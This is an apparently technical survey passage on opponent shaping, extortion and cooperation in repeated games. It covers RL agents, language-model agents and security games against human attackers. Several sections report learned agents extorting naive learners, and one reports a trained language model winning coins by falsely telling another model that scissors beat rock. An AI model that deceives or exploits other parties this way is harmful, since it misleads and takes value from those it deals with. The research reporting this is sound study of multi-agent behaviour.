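The cynical version of the agent defects in the first round whatever the responder does. The responder cooperates and accepts −3, because this gets the agent to cooperate in the second round. Both then cooperate for four rounds, and the responder defects in the final round. The responder's total is −3 − 4 + 0 = −7, and the agent's is 0 − 4 − 3 = −7. If the responder also defected in the first round, it could get no more than −8.

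| Agent's policy | Agent against best responder | Best responder | Each of two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | −8 | −5 | −6 |
| Defect first, then copy | −7 | −7 | −12 |
| Always defect | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| Always cooperate | −18 | 0 | −6 |

The agent gains 1 point by defecting first, and the responder loses 2. An agent whose only opponent is a best responder will therefore learn to defect first. But when this agent plays a copy of itself, both defect in the first round and then repeat each other's defections until the game ends. Each gets −12, while two tit-for-tat players would each get −6. In a longer game, the agent still gains 1 point against a best responder, but its loss against a copy, relative to tit-for-tat, grows by 1 point with every extra round.

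Opening with a defection is a mild form of exploitation. When Aghajohari and colleagues gave the agent exact gradients of its expected return, the version without self-play learned a full extortion policy, as M-FOS had. The difference may arise because the search program fixes the agent's random choices before picking its own path. It can then take advantage of any randomness in the agent's policy, and extortion relies on randomness.

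Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) provide some independent support in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. They compared their own method, Shaper, with M-FOS and the Good Shepherd in a long prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that learned by PPO. According to the 2023 version of their paper, all three learned policies resembling extortion. The opponent was a learner, not an exact best responder, but in all three methods the agent's objective still rewards whatever it can get out of an adaptive opponent and does not penalise a policy that would do badly against itself.

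### Why playing a copy removes the incentive

In a symmetric game, two copies of the same policy have the same expected return, because exchanging their seats changes nothing. Each copy's return is therefore half of the total:

> R₁(θ, θ) = ½ [ R₁(θ, θ) + R₂(θ, θ) ]

When an agent plays against a copy of itself, anything one copy takes from the other cancels out, so the agent can raise its return only by raising their combined return. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that the self-play update is proportional to the update for two players who share their rewards equally.

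In the six-round experiment, both parts of the agent's training used the same learning rate, so the agent in effect maximised the sum of its return against the best responder and its return against a copy of itself. That sum is −14 for tit-for-tat and −19 for the cynical version, which defects first. Always defecting and always cooperating both give −24, and no other deterministic policy based on the previous round does better than −14. The cynical version would beat tit-for-tat only if the self-play return had less than a sixth of the weight of the return against the best responder.

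Neither term would be enough alone. Training with shared rewards and no responder tends to produce unconditional cooperators, which a selfish opponent can exploit. Training against the responder encourages the agent to retaliate, while training with a copy of itself discourages it from defecting first.

The term disappears in a symmetric zero-sum game. Two copies of an agent playing rock-paper-scissors average zero against each other however well they play, so their expected return is the same for every θ and its gradient is zero. Programs such as Solly can still learn zero-sum games through ordinary self-play because it holds the copy fixed and improves only one side, whereas the term used here changes both sides together. Losing the term matters little, because a zero-sum game has no joint gains for an extortioner to take.

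Adding the self-play term also changes the agent's goal. In the six-round game, the agent gives up the extra point it could have taken from a best responder, but becomes a better partner for copies of itself. A developer who cared only about the agent's payoff against a best responder would have no reason to add the term.

### How far the evidence goes

The arithmetic of the six-round game is exact, and each version of the agent learned the same kind of policy over ten training runs. There is much less evidence behind the Coin Game results. Aghajohari and colleagues trained each version of Best Response Shaping three times and POLA six times, and averaged 32 games for each pair of agents. The difference between exploiting cooperators and cooperating with them is large enough that it is unlikely to be chance, but three runs are too few to tell how often training fails.

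The Coin Game ablation did not isolate the effect of self-play, because agents without it also trained at a higher learning rate, and their detective practised against 2,048 stored versions of the agent instead of 512. The six-round experiment used equal learning rates and no detective network, and its results support the same explanation, so self-play is very probably the main cause. The size of its effect in the Coin Game is less certain. None of these experiments varied the weight on self-play to find where extortion begins.

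There are also doubts about the Coin Game. Khan and colleagues consider it inadequate for studying long-term interactions, and the 2023 version of their paper notes that it allows for simple shaping strategies. Its results can be hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues reported that M-FOS taught a learning opponent to pick up more coins of its own color. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) disputes this, arguing that M-FOS arrives already trained and collects coins before the opponent can reach them, so the opponent learns little. The score alone doesn't show whether an agent shaped its opponent's learning or was just faster.

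The grid had nine squares and two players, and the tree search only approximates a best response. In a larger game, a stronger search might find a way to gain by defecting that this one missed. Aghajohari and colleagues say that extending the method beyond two players is not straightforward, and that a detective in a more complex game may need to train on a wider range of policies.

### Cheaper ways to include the reply

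Later methods dropped the detective but kept the idea that the agent's policy changes the opponent's reply. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque et al., 2024) assumes that the opponent knows roughly how valuable each action is to it and picks better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their value. The agent estimates these values from games it has already played. Because its own policy affects them, it can calculate how changing its behavior would change the opponent's choices. The update has the same two terms as in Best Response Shaping, but this formula replaces the detective's prediction.

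In the Coin Game, LOQA agents scored an average of 0.3 when playing each other and −0.05 against a player that always defects. LOQA trained in 2 hours, and POLA took 8 on the same hardware. Every LOQA run passed a demanding test of cooperation and retaliation on grids up to 6 × 6, and one of three runs narrowly failed at 7 × 7. No POLA or M-FOS run passed on a grid larger than 3 × 3.

Removing self-play from LOQA had only a small effect, making the agents slightly less cooperative with each other. This differs from the earlier ablation, and it seems likely that the reason is that extortion requires a training partner that only responds. A LOQA agent trained without self-play still meets a second LOQA agent, which tries to shape it in return and does not simply accept any terms that beat mutual defection. Aghajohari and colleagues did not test this explanation.

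Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the calculation further. An action's advantage is how much better it is for a player than that player's average in the same situation. Ordinary policy-gradient training makes an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A¹. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

> A¹ₜ + βγ × (discounted sum of the agent's past advantages) × A²ₜ

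where A² is the opponent's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β reflects how strongly the opponent favours better actions. Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for the opponent, and write S for the sum over the past. Training then makes cooperation more likely if −1 + 2βγS is positive, which requires the interaction so far to have gone well for the agent. If it has gone badly, S is negative and cooperation becomes even less attractive than it would be to a selfish learner. The result resembles tit-for-tat, and in a 16-round prisoner's dilemma that is close to what the agents learned.

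Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA and LOQA contain products of the two players' advantages, like the extra term in their own method. The result for LOLA requires a condition on how the policies are parameterised, and the result for LOQA holds up to a scaling factor. They also prove that their extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium. This makes the method stable, but it also means that the term doesn't help two agents escape permanent defection once they are stuck in it.

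Because the formula needs so little computation, Duque and colleagues could use it in a game where seven agents see only part of the screen and harvest apples that stop growing back if too many are eaten. Their best agent scored 1.63 on a scale where random play gets 0 and an exploitative baseline gets 1, while the best competing method scored 0.94. In a bargaining game, agents trained by PPO on their own rewards made greedy demands. Agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards cooperated with each other, but the selfish agents exploited them. The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by agents that always defected.

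Others have since used the method on new problems. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models, and *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a version that sums the extra term over all the other players.

These later results do not show whether a best responder could exploit the agents, which is what the tree search tested for POLA. Duque and colleagues tested finished Coin Game agents against a league of other trained agents and simple fixed policies, as in the LOQA experiments. None of those opponents had searched for the best reply to the agent it faced, so an agent could do well in the league and still have a weakness that a best responder would find.

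Some of the results have also been hard to reproduce. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tried to repeat published prisoner's dilemma results before entering each method in a tournament. LOQA succeeded in one of three runs with the settings in its paper and in none of three with the settings in its released code. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs, but Lee and colleagues had to rebuild that experiment without released code. M-FOS passed the same kind of check. These failures are in the simplest game and may come from implementation details, but they suggest that the methods that need less compute are more fragile than their original results imply.

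### Cooperating with copies and exploiting everyone else

Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, shows a limit of self-play. They devoted 40% of its training to games between copies of the agent, crediting each copy with the pair's average return, and another 40% to games against naive learners. The agent does not see the opponent's policy or payoffs. Between matches, a learned rule adjusts the agent's policy based on what happened in the previous match.

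In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two copies of DUOS ended up cooperating in 99.8% of rounds. Against a naive learner, DUOS cooperated in only 16.4% of rounds by the end of 50 matches, while the learner cooperated in 92.9%. On a scale where mutual cooperation scores 3 and mutual defection 1, DUOS averaged 3.96 in the tournament and the learner 0.90. Lee and colleagues also replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start. The learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so most of its cooperation came from the way DUOS kept changing its policy.

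Self-play therefore prevents an agent from exploiting others only if it has to treat them as it treats its copies. In the six-round game, an agent that remembers one round and opens with a defection does this against every opponent. DUOS can adjust to how its opponent behaves over many matches, which lets it exploit a learner and cooperate with a copy. Adami and Hintze had considered a policy that does this by recognising its own kind. Here, training produced similar behavior without anyone designing a recognition signal.

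The tournament also showed that agents trained only to exploit learners can do badly against each other. Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS and Shaper against naive learners and entered both in a game of chicken, where each player scores 3 if both yield and 0 if they crash. Against naive learners, each agent scored about 3.9 per round. Against each other, M-FOS scored 0.06 and Shaper 0.26, because both kept going straight.

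## Are agents that adapt during play exploitable in the same way?

Most of the learning opponents described so far adapt by changing their parameters between games. A sequence model, a network that takes in the history of play before each move, can adapt during a game while its weights stay fixed. If it has trained against many kinds of opponent, it can infer from the history which kind it faces and play a best response. Another agent can then learn to extort it, much as a leader extorts an exact best responder. But when both agents adapt in this way and continue training, their attempts to extort each other can lead them to cooperate.

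### Learning with fixed weights

Suppose an agent plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma against opponents with memory-one policies, whose four probabilities of cooperating are random numbers between 0 and 1. If the current opponent has cooperated k times out of n after a particular outcome, the agent's best estimate of that probability is (k + 1)/(n + 2). For example, if the opponent has defected all four times after mutual defection, the estimate is one in six. An agent that kept four such estimates and played the best reply to them would start with no information about its opponent but soon come close to a best response.

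A network can learn this rule through training, without anyone programming it in. No single way of playing suits every opponent, and the history is the only clue to which opponent the network faces, so training favours networks that use the history. The network stores what it learns about an opponent in its internal activations, which reset before the next game.

Weis and colleagues trained agents in this way on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 and mutual defection gave 0. A player who defected alone got 2, and the other lost 1. Each payoff is 2 higher than in the negative-payoff game from the earlier experiments, so cooperating still lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Against an opponent that reacts only to the agent's last move, the agent benefits from cooperating if doing so raises the opponent's probability of cooperating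 next by more than one half. If the opponent's probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection are random, this happens only one time in eight.

Training against a pool of random policies therefore mostly rewards defection, but the agent also learns to recognise the opponents that make cooperation worthwhile, including memory-one extortioners.

### From adaptation to extortion

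Weis and colleagues first trained an agent only against random memory-one policies. When they tested it against particular fixed policies, it moved to the best response within the game. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent still adapted within each game, so it kept responding to the incentive to cooperate, and the new agent learned to extort it.

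They ran the experiment with two learning algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard method in which each agent improves its own return and treats the other player as part of the environment. Predictive policy improvement (PPI), their own method, trains a network to predict the agent's moves, observations and rewards. Before each move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds, then favours moves with higher simulated returns. The network then retrains on the resulting games.

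The extorting agent earned about 0.9 per round with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C. The PPI agent earned more than its opponent, but slightly less than it would have if both players had always cooperated. The A2C agent earned more than it would have from mutual cooperation, and its opponent could have averaged at most 0.5. The most any policy can earn against an exact best responder in this game is 1.5.

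The two results may have different causes. Weis and colleagues describe the PPI agent's play as fairly regular extortion, but they suggest that the A2C agent's irregular play reflects a complex strategy aimed at its particular opponent. Some of the A2C agent's extra profit may therefore have come from mistakes by the frozen network that an exact best responder would not make.

### Why two extortioners can end up cooperating

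Weis and colleagues then took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Within each game, each agent's play drew more cooperation from the other. The weight updates reinforced this change, and the PPI agents (ten random seeds) moved towards cooperation. The A2C agents (five seeds) also did so at first, but some pairs could later fall back into mutual defection.

The move towards cooperation is surprising because two fixed extortioners get stuck in mutual defection. Suppose both use a memory-one policy that demands three times the other's surplus. They cooperate with probability 6/7 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating alone, 5/14 after defecting alone and 0 after mutual defection. If one of them cooperates once after mutual defection, it loses 1 point in that round, but the other may cooperate in return, and they then cooperate some of the time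 before returning to mutual defection. Over the whole episode, the one that cooperated first gains 1.75 points on average and the other gains 5.25. Each extortioner can therefore increase its own payoff by cooperating more often after mutual defection, and an algorithm that follows its own payoff can learn to do so.

The full experiment combined all these pressures from the start. Each agent played half its games against random memory-one policies and half against another learning agent, without being told which it faced. With both training algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. Partway through training, they began games by trying to extort the other learner, then cooperated more as the game went on. When the game's history suggested that the opponent was a fixed policy that did not reciprocate, they mostly defected.

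Two variations ended in mutual defection with both algorithms. In one, Weis and colleagues removed the random policies, so agents met only other learners and had little reason to learn how to adapt. In the other, they kept the random policies but identified the opponent at the start of each game by giving the agent the random policy's probabilities, or a row of zeros if the opponent was a learner. The agent no longer had to infer anything from the history, and it could learn one way of playing against fixed policies and another against learners. The learners then played each other much as two naive learners do, and also ended up defecting.

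The second variation is more informative because the opponents were as diverse as before. It suggests that the agents cooperate partly because they can't tell in advance whether an opponent is a learner. The first variation is a little harder to interpret for PPI, because Weis and colleagues also replaced the games used to pretrain its network with random sequences of moves.

### The earlier account, with learners that update their weights

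Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea that extortion can turn into cooperation in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. They distinguished naive learners, which update their weights after every batch of games, from learning-aware agents, which see many successive games and maximise their total return over all of them. In the work of Weis and colleagues, one network can play both roles, because its adaptation within a game replaces the naive learner's updates and its slower weight updates replace the learning-aware agent's training.

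Meulemans and colleagues used the same payoffs and memory-one policies, for which they could calculate returns exactly. A learning-aware agent learned to extort a naive learner even if it started out always defecting. Two agents that had learned extortion this way began to cooperate when they trained against each other. In mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents, the learning-aware agents learned to cooperate, but in groups of only learning-aware agents, they all kept defecting. The results held across 32 seeds.

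An agent that always defects against a naive learner can discover that it would do better with a policy that teaches the learner to cooperate. In a group without naive learners, no agent sees another learn during its games, so it gets no such evidence against defecting. An extortioner playing other learning-aware agents, however, does better by becoming more cooperative, because they refuse to settle for a small share.

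Meulemans and colleagues found that agents using LOLA, which anticipates an opponent's next learning steps, cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but earned little when they looked many steps ahead. The same account explains this result. With a short look-ahead, the imagined opponent stays close to the real one, which is another LOLA agent with its own demands. The imagined opponent becomes an ordinary naive learner when the look-ahead is long, and the agent learns to extort it. A new naive learner trained against one of the policies learned with a 20-step look-ahead accepted unfair cooperation, which confirms that the policy was extortionate and not just uncooperative. Adding the missing incentive back to the update improved the agents' returns.

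To move beyond exact calculations, Meulemans and colleagues needed a way to credit each move for its effect on the opponent's learning. A naive learner usually updates on a batch of games, so one move in one game has only a small effect on the update, but that update changes the learner's behaviour in all later games. Their method, COALA-PG, credits each move with later returns averaged over the whole batch, and sums these small effects so that they don't vanish in large batches. Agents with a recurrent network trained this way reproduced the earlier findings. They extorted naive learners and, after training in a mixed group, cooperated with each other. Agents with the same network ended up defecting when trained with M-FOS's update rule, which puts too much weight on the current game.

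They also tested COALA-PG in a game where two players pick apples and must clean a river to keep the apples growing. A player can also freeze the other for a while by "zapping" it. COALA-PG agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and less of the zapping. Even though they were exploited, the naive learners earned more than they did against agents trained by the other methods, because there were more apples to pick.

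### What the argument requires

The cooperative outcome depends on each agent meeting others that can make extortion less rewarding. The frozen agent in the extortion experiment could adapt within a game, but its weights never changed, so it could not learn to demand better terms. Nothing in that experiment gave the extorting agent a reason to become fairer.

A later tournament supports the claim that practice against naive learners alone is not enough. Lee and colleagues rebuilt COALA-PG and trained it only to shape naive learners, without the mixed group, and it came last of nine methods in the prisoner's dilemma. The result is weak evidence about COALA-PG itself, because the rebuilt version left out half of the original training method.

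Cooperation in the PPI experiments may have a second cause. The PPI network predicts what the agent will observe next from the move it has just made, and that observation includes the opponent's simultaneous move. If two similar agents often make the same choice, the network can learn to predict that the opponent cooperates when the agent does. A standard best response ignores such correlations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which inspired PPI, allows for them in its "subjective embedded equilibrium", where each agent does the best it can according to its own predictions and experience never contradicts those predictions. Mutual cooperation can be such an equilibrium. This cannot fully explain the cooperation, however, because A2C agents, which have no such predictive model, also learned to cooperate in the mixed pool.

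Mutual inference can also go wrong when players sometimes make unintended moves. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) finds that one accidental defection can make an agent suspect hostility and retaliate. The other agent then correctly infers hostility from the retaliation and retaliates in turn, so cooperation collapses. The damage is temporary against tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat has no beliefs for the accident to change. Weis and colleagues' agents sometimes chose moves at random, but the game always carried out their choices.

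The networks in these experiments were also small, and Weis and colleagues' main results come from one two-player game. They treat 100 rounds as close enough to an endless game for networks of this size. A more capable agent might exploit the game's known end, since nobody can punish a defection in the last round.

### Language models that keep training

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether one language model could steer another's training. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and each chose its move by producing a single word or letter. The exploited opponent was a naive learner that updated its weights after every 20-round game and saw only the previous round within a game. The shaper updated only after five such games, and its prompt included a count of all the outcomes so far.

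The table gives average payoffs per round after training, across five seeds, or ten for the pairs of naive learners in chicken and stag hunt. The last column gives the most a leader could get against an exact best responder with the game payoffs used.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Opponent | Leader's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | 3.67 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
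| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 | 4 |

In chicken, the shaper went straight and its opponent yielded, as in the earlier examples of commitment. In stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely hunt hare alone. In this game, the shaper led its opponent to an outcome that was better for both.

The other two results go beyond exploiting a best response. An exact best responder would have earned at least 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0 in matching pennies. The opponent got much less because it had learned a poor reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first kept its opponent cooperating and then gradually stopped cooperating itself. This probably worked because a model that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting, so its training gives it little evidence that defecting would earn more.

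The shaper's advantage did not come just from its longer prompt. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a running count of outcomes within each game, both still ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper also succeeded against opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. All the tests used one small model, and the players could not talk to each other.

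### Language models that adapt only in context

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* tested models that could talk and whose weights were fixed. In its game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, each gets a share in proportion to its request. The hands and requests become public before the next round.

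The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to maximise its own reward against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to gain at the large one's expense, and the gap widened with further training. They repeated this with three seeds. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, the same thing happened after about 150 steps.

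The exploited models could adapt only through what they read during the game. The trained model exploited them in the sense used in poker, by profiting from their mistakes rather than from optimal replies. In one exchange, the trained model held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock. The trained model claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted. A best responder would have noticed that it had the winning hand.

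The researchers also trained Qwen over eight seeds with Advantage Alignment, which favours moves that help the opponent when past play has gone well for the agent. They compared the results with "greedy" agents trained on their own reward and "joint-reward" agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

| First agent | Second agent | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
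| Joint-reward | Joint-reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Joint-reward | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Joint-reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

A new agent trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate with it instead of exploiting it. The method was not fully reliable, since two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play.

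Training can also produce stronger negotiators. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained 30-billion-parameter model obtained more than double the surplus that larger models did, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. It also did well against stronger counterparts it had not faced in training. These results don't show whether the gains come from a counterpart's best responses or from its mistakes.

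It is less clear whether language models act as best responders without special training. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested frozen models in 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against fixed extortionate and generous policies. It reports that ordinary instruction-tuned models often kept cooperating after the other player defected, while reasoning models gave too much weight to immediate payoffs. A short reminder to maximise total payoff over all rounds made several reasoning models more reciprocal.

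One of their measures compares how often a model cooperates with generous and with extortionate opponents, and they count a small difference as a failure to adapt. This is hard to interpret as a test of exploitability, because cooperation is the best reply to both kinds of policy except near the end of the game. An exact best responder would therefore score close to zero, just like a model that cooperated with everyone.

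Language models are not always too cooperative. *CoopEval* (2026) finds that all the modern models it tested defected throughout in social dilemmas with no added mechanism to sustain cooperation. Larger models are also not always harder to beat. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), language models played as seeker or hider against an opponent that models how other agents learn. Qwen2.5 scored −4.9 and −11.1 in the two roles with 3 billion parameters, and −13.0 and −16.1 with 72 billion. More reasoning effort did not consistently improve results. Some of these comparisons mix different prompts and budgets, so they show only that greater size and effort do not guarantee better play.

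Training can make language agents adapt better in context. *MAGE* (2026) trains them over three successive episodes and optimises the return of the last one, so they can use the first two to learn about the opponent. In tic-tac-toe and a small poker game, the agents learned to exploit the weaknesses of particular opponents.

Such adaptation can create a new weakness if the agent assumes that its opponent's policy is fixed. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a language model agent predicts its opponent's moves in repeated negotiations by imitating the opponent's average past behaviour, then uses these predictions to choose its own moves. Fictitious play also assumes a fixed policy, and the leader's two-phase plan exploited this assumption in the steering game. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives algorithms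 for finding such plans against any learner that responds only to how often each action has occurred, and shows how to approximate a good plan when the learner's exact rule is unknown. An agent that relies on average past behaviour may therefore be open to the same kind of deception, even though its weights never change.

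## What if the real opponent does not reply optimally?

A leader that plans for a perfect best responder usually chooses a policy that makes the responder only barely prefer the reply the leader wants. It has no reason to leave a larger margin, because a perfect responder picks the better reply however small the difference. But people, learning algorithms and trained networks make mistakes, most easily when two replies have nearly equal payoffs. The best policy against a perfect responder can therefore do badly against a slightly imperfect one.

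### What a small mistake costs

In the U/D game, the leader's best commitment is an even mix of U and D, which gives it a payoff of 2.5 if the responder plays R. At that mix, L and R both give the responder 0.5, so a responder that picks L loses nothing, but the leader's payoff falls to 0.5. Playing U 49% of the time barely helps, since picking L then lowers the responder's payoff by 0.02 and still lowers the leader's by 2.

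Suppose the responder follows a logit rule, which means it chooses each reply with a probability proportional to e raised to λ times that reply's expected payoff. The number λ is the responder's precision. At zero it picks at random, and as λ grows it approaches an exact best responder. With a precision of 5, and a leader that plays U with probability p, the rule gives

> Probability of R = 1 / (1 + e^(−5(1 − 2p)))

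The leader earns 2 + p when the responder plays R and p when it plays L.

| Leader plays U | Logit responder plays R | Leader earns against it | Leader earns against an exact responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 99% | 1.99 | 2 |
| 21% | 95% | 2.11 | 2.21 |
| 40% | 73% | 1.86 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 2.5 |

At this precision, the leader does best by playing U about 21% of the time. Compared with the even mix, the leader gets about 0.6 more if the responder is as imprecise as assumed, but 0.29 less if the responder is exact. The imprecise responder averages 0.76 against this leader, more than the 0.5 an exact responder gets from the even mix. A responder known to make mistakes can get a higher payoff than a perfect one because the leader has to make the right reply clearly worth choosing.

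The same thing happens with extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A leader that demands χ times the responder's surplus earns more as χ grows, as long as the responder keeps cooperating. Suppose the responder applies the logit rule, again with a precision of 5, to its average payoff per round to choose between always cooperating and always defecting.

| χ | Leader earns from an exact responder | Logit responder cooperates | Leader earns from it on average |
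|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.73 | 99% | 3.70 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 95% | 3.79 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 83% | 3.58 |
| 100 | 4.31 | 54% | 2.79 |

Against an exact responder, more greed always pays. Here the best demand is close to χ = 5.

Von Stackelberg's quantity game has no ties, but the leader's profit is still sensitive to small errors by the rival. The leader makes 54 units, and the rival's best reply is 27. If the rival makes 30 instead, its own profit drops from 729 to 720, which it might never notice, but the leader's drops from 1,458 to 1,296, the same as it would have earned without leading. If the rival makes 24, it also loses 9, but the leader gains 162. Errors that average zero therefore leave the leader's average profit unchanged. In the U/D game, errors can't average out because the only possible mistake hurts the leader.

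In a two-player zero-sum game, a mistake by the responder never leaves the leader worse off, because the best reply is the one that hurts the leader most. A suboptimal reply can therefore hurt the leader only in general-sum games.

### People as attackers

Much of the evidence on real responders comes from experiments on security games, in which a defender is the leader and people play the attackers. In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) had 218 people play 2,960 of these games. Three pirates guarded eight doors, and each player tried to steal treasure from behind one door. Players saw both sides' rewards and penalties for every door, and in one condition they also saw the exact probability that each door was guarded.

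One of the defences came from DOBSS, a program that computes the best commitment against a perfect responder. Los Angeles International Airport had used it since 2007. The main alternative was a new program, COBRA, which changes two of DOBSS's assumptions. COBRA allows for an attacker who picks any door within 2.5 points of the best, and prepares for whichever of those choices is worst for the defender. It also assumes that people perceive the guards as more evenly spread than they are. If x is the true chance of a guard pattern, COBRA assumes people act as if it were α × (the chance if all patterns were equally likely) + (1 − α) × x.

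In the first of four sets of payoffs, DOBSS predicted that the defender would earn 0.39 per game, but the defender earned −2.19 against people who had full information about the guards. Only 12.5% of them chose the predicted door, the share expected from picking among eight doors at random. The defender lost more than 4.5 points on average when they attacked either of two other doors. A version of COBRA with α at 0.37 predicted that the defender would earn −0.30, and the defender earned −0.33.

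This gap overstates how much a defender usually loses by assuming a perfect responder, because Pita and colleagues chose three of the four sets so that small deviations would hurt the defender. In the third set, where those deviations did the least harm, DOBSS significantly outperformed every rival under full information. COBRA scored higher than DOBSS there, −1.35 to −1.5, only after the researchers tried a new value of α on 40 more people.

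α is also hard to interpret. People who have seen the exact probabilities should have no need to guess, so α should be zero for them. The researchers therefore expected the version with α at 0.37 to do poorly in that condition, but it didn't. They suggest that people find it hard to work out a good reply when the guards are spread very evenly. If they are right, α is more a correction that happened to work than a measurement of what people believed.

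### Mistakes without a cutoff

COBRA treats a door just inside its 2.5-point limit as a possible target but ignores a door just outside it. *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2011) replaced this cutoff with quantal response, behavioural game theorists' name for the idea behind the logit rule. In this model, people choose better targets more often, but every target has some chance of being chosen. The defender then picks the patrol pattern with the highest expected payoff given those probabilities.

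The extended study, *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013), fitted the precision to people's choices and got 0.76 from the earlier pirate games and 0.55 from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. At 0.55, a target worth one point more to the attacker is about 1.7 times as likely to attract an attack. (Precision depends on the payoff scale. These games had rewards of up to 10 and penalties of up to −10, so the figures don't compare directly with the 5 used above.)

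At least 80 people played each game. Across seven sets of payoffs, the quantal-response defences did significantly better than DOBSS in six and COBRA in five, though for one version of the defence, one of the COBRA comparisons was significant only at the 10% level. In one set, COBRA left a target almost unguarded because attackers would gain 1 if they succeeded and lose 10 if they were caught. About 10% of people attacked it anyway, and the defender lost 6 each time they succeeded.

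Quantal response improved predictions of how people's choices would be distributed among targets other than the attacker's best reply. Its most likely target is always the best reply, which a perfect-responder model also predicts, and both were wrong about 67% of people in the games not used for fitting. A defender needs to know how the other choices are distributed because an attack on a neglected target can do more damage than several attacks on the expected one.

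A fitted model depends on good data, and security agencies have few attacks to learn from. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) proposed a method called MATCH that needs no model of how people choose. If the attacker deviates from its best response, MATCH limits the defender's loss to β times the attacker's loss. In the U/D game, a leader with β = 4 would play U a quarter of the time. If the responder wrongly picked L, it would lose 0.5 and the leader would lose 2.

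With β fixed at 1, MATCH did as well as or better than quantal response in over 90% of 104 settings, which 363 people played a total of 8,823 times. That included comparisons in which quantal response's precision was carefully fitted and MATCH was untuned. The result raised the possibility that modelling the attacker was not worth the effort.

### Do models of mistakes transfer to other people and games?

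Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, defended modelling by changing what the responder cares about. They kept the logit rule but replaced expected payoff with a weighted sum of what people see on the screen:

> −9.85 × (chance of a guard) + 0.37 × (reward) + 0.15 × (penalty, a negative number)

Expected payoff multiplies probabilities by rewards and penalties, but this model takes a weighted sum of them, as someone using a rough rule of thumb might. The researchers fitted the weights to 33 people playing ten games, then tested the model on 100 other sets of payoffs. Its predictions were statistically consistent with people's choices in 51% of those sets, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

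They then compared defences based on this model with MATCH on 22 sets of payoffs, in experiments with a total of 547 people and 11,102 games. In the table, only statistically significant differences count as wins.

| Attackers and game | Model wins | No clear difference | MATCH wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, original weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
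| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. They played somewhat more precisely than the online workers, with a fitted precision of 0.91 against 0.77, but were still far from perfect responders. Against them, the model's defence earned more than DOBSS in all 22 sets, and the difference was significant in 19.

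A model fitted to one group in one game was still somewhat useful elsewhere, but it lost much of its advantage over MATCH, which needed no fitting. With 24 targets, fitting new weights to 388 choices restored most of that advantage. The advantage also came partly from weak settings in MATCH. When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the same weighted sum and used their model to help choose β, the model's lead in the original game narrowed to five wins against three.

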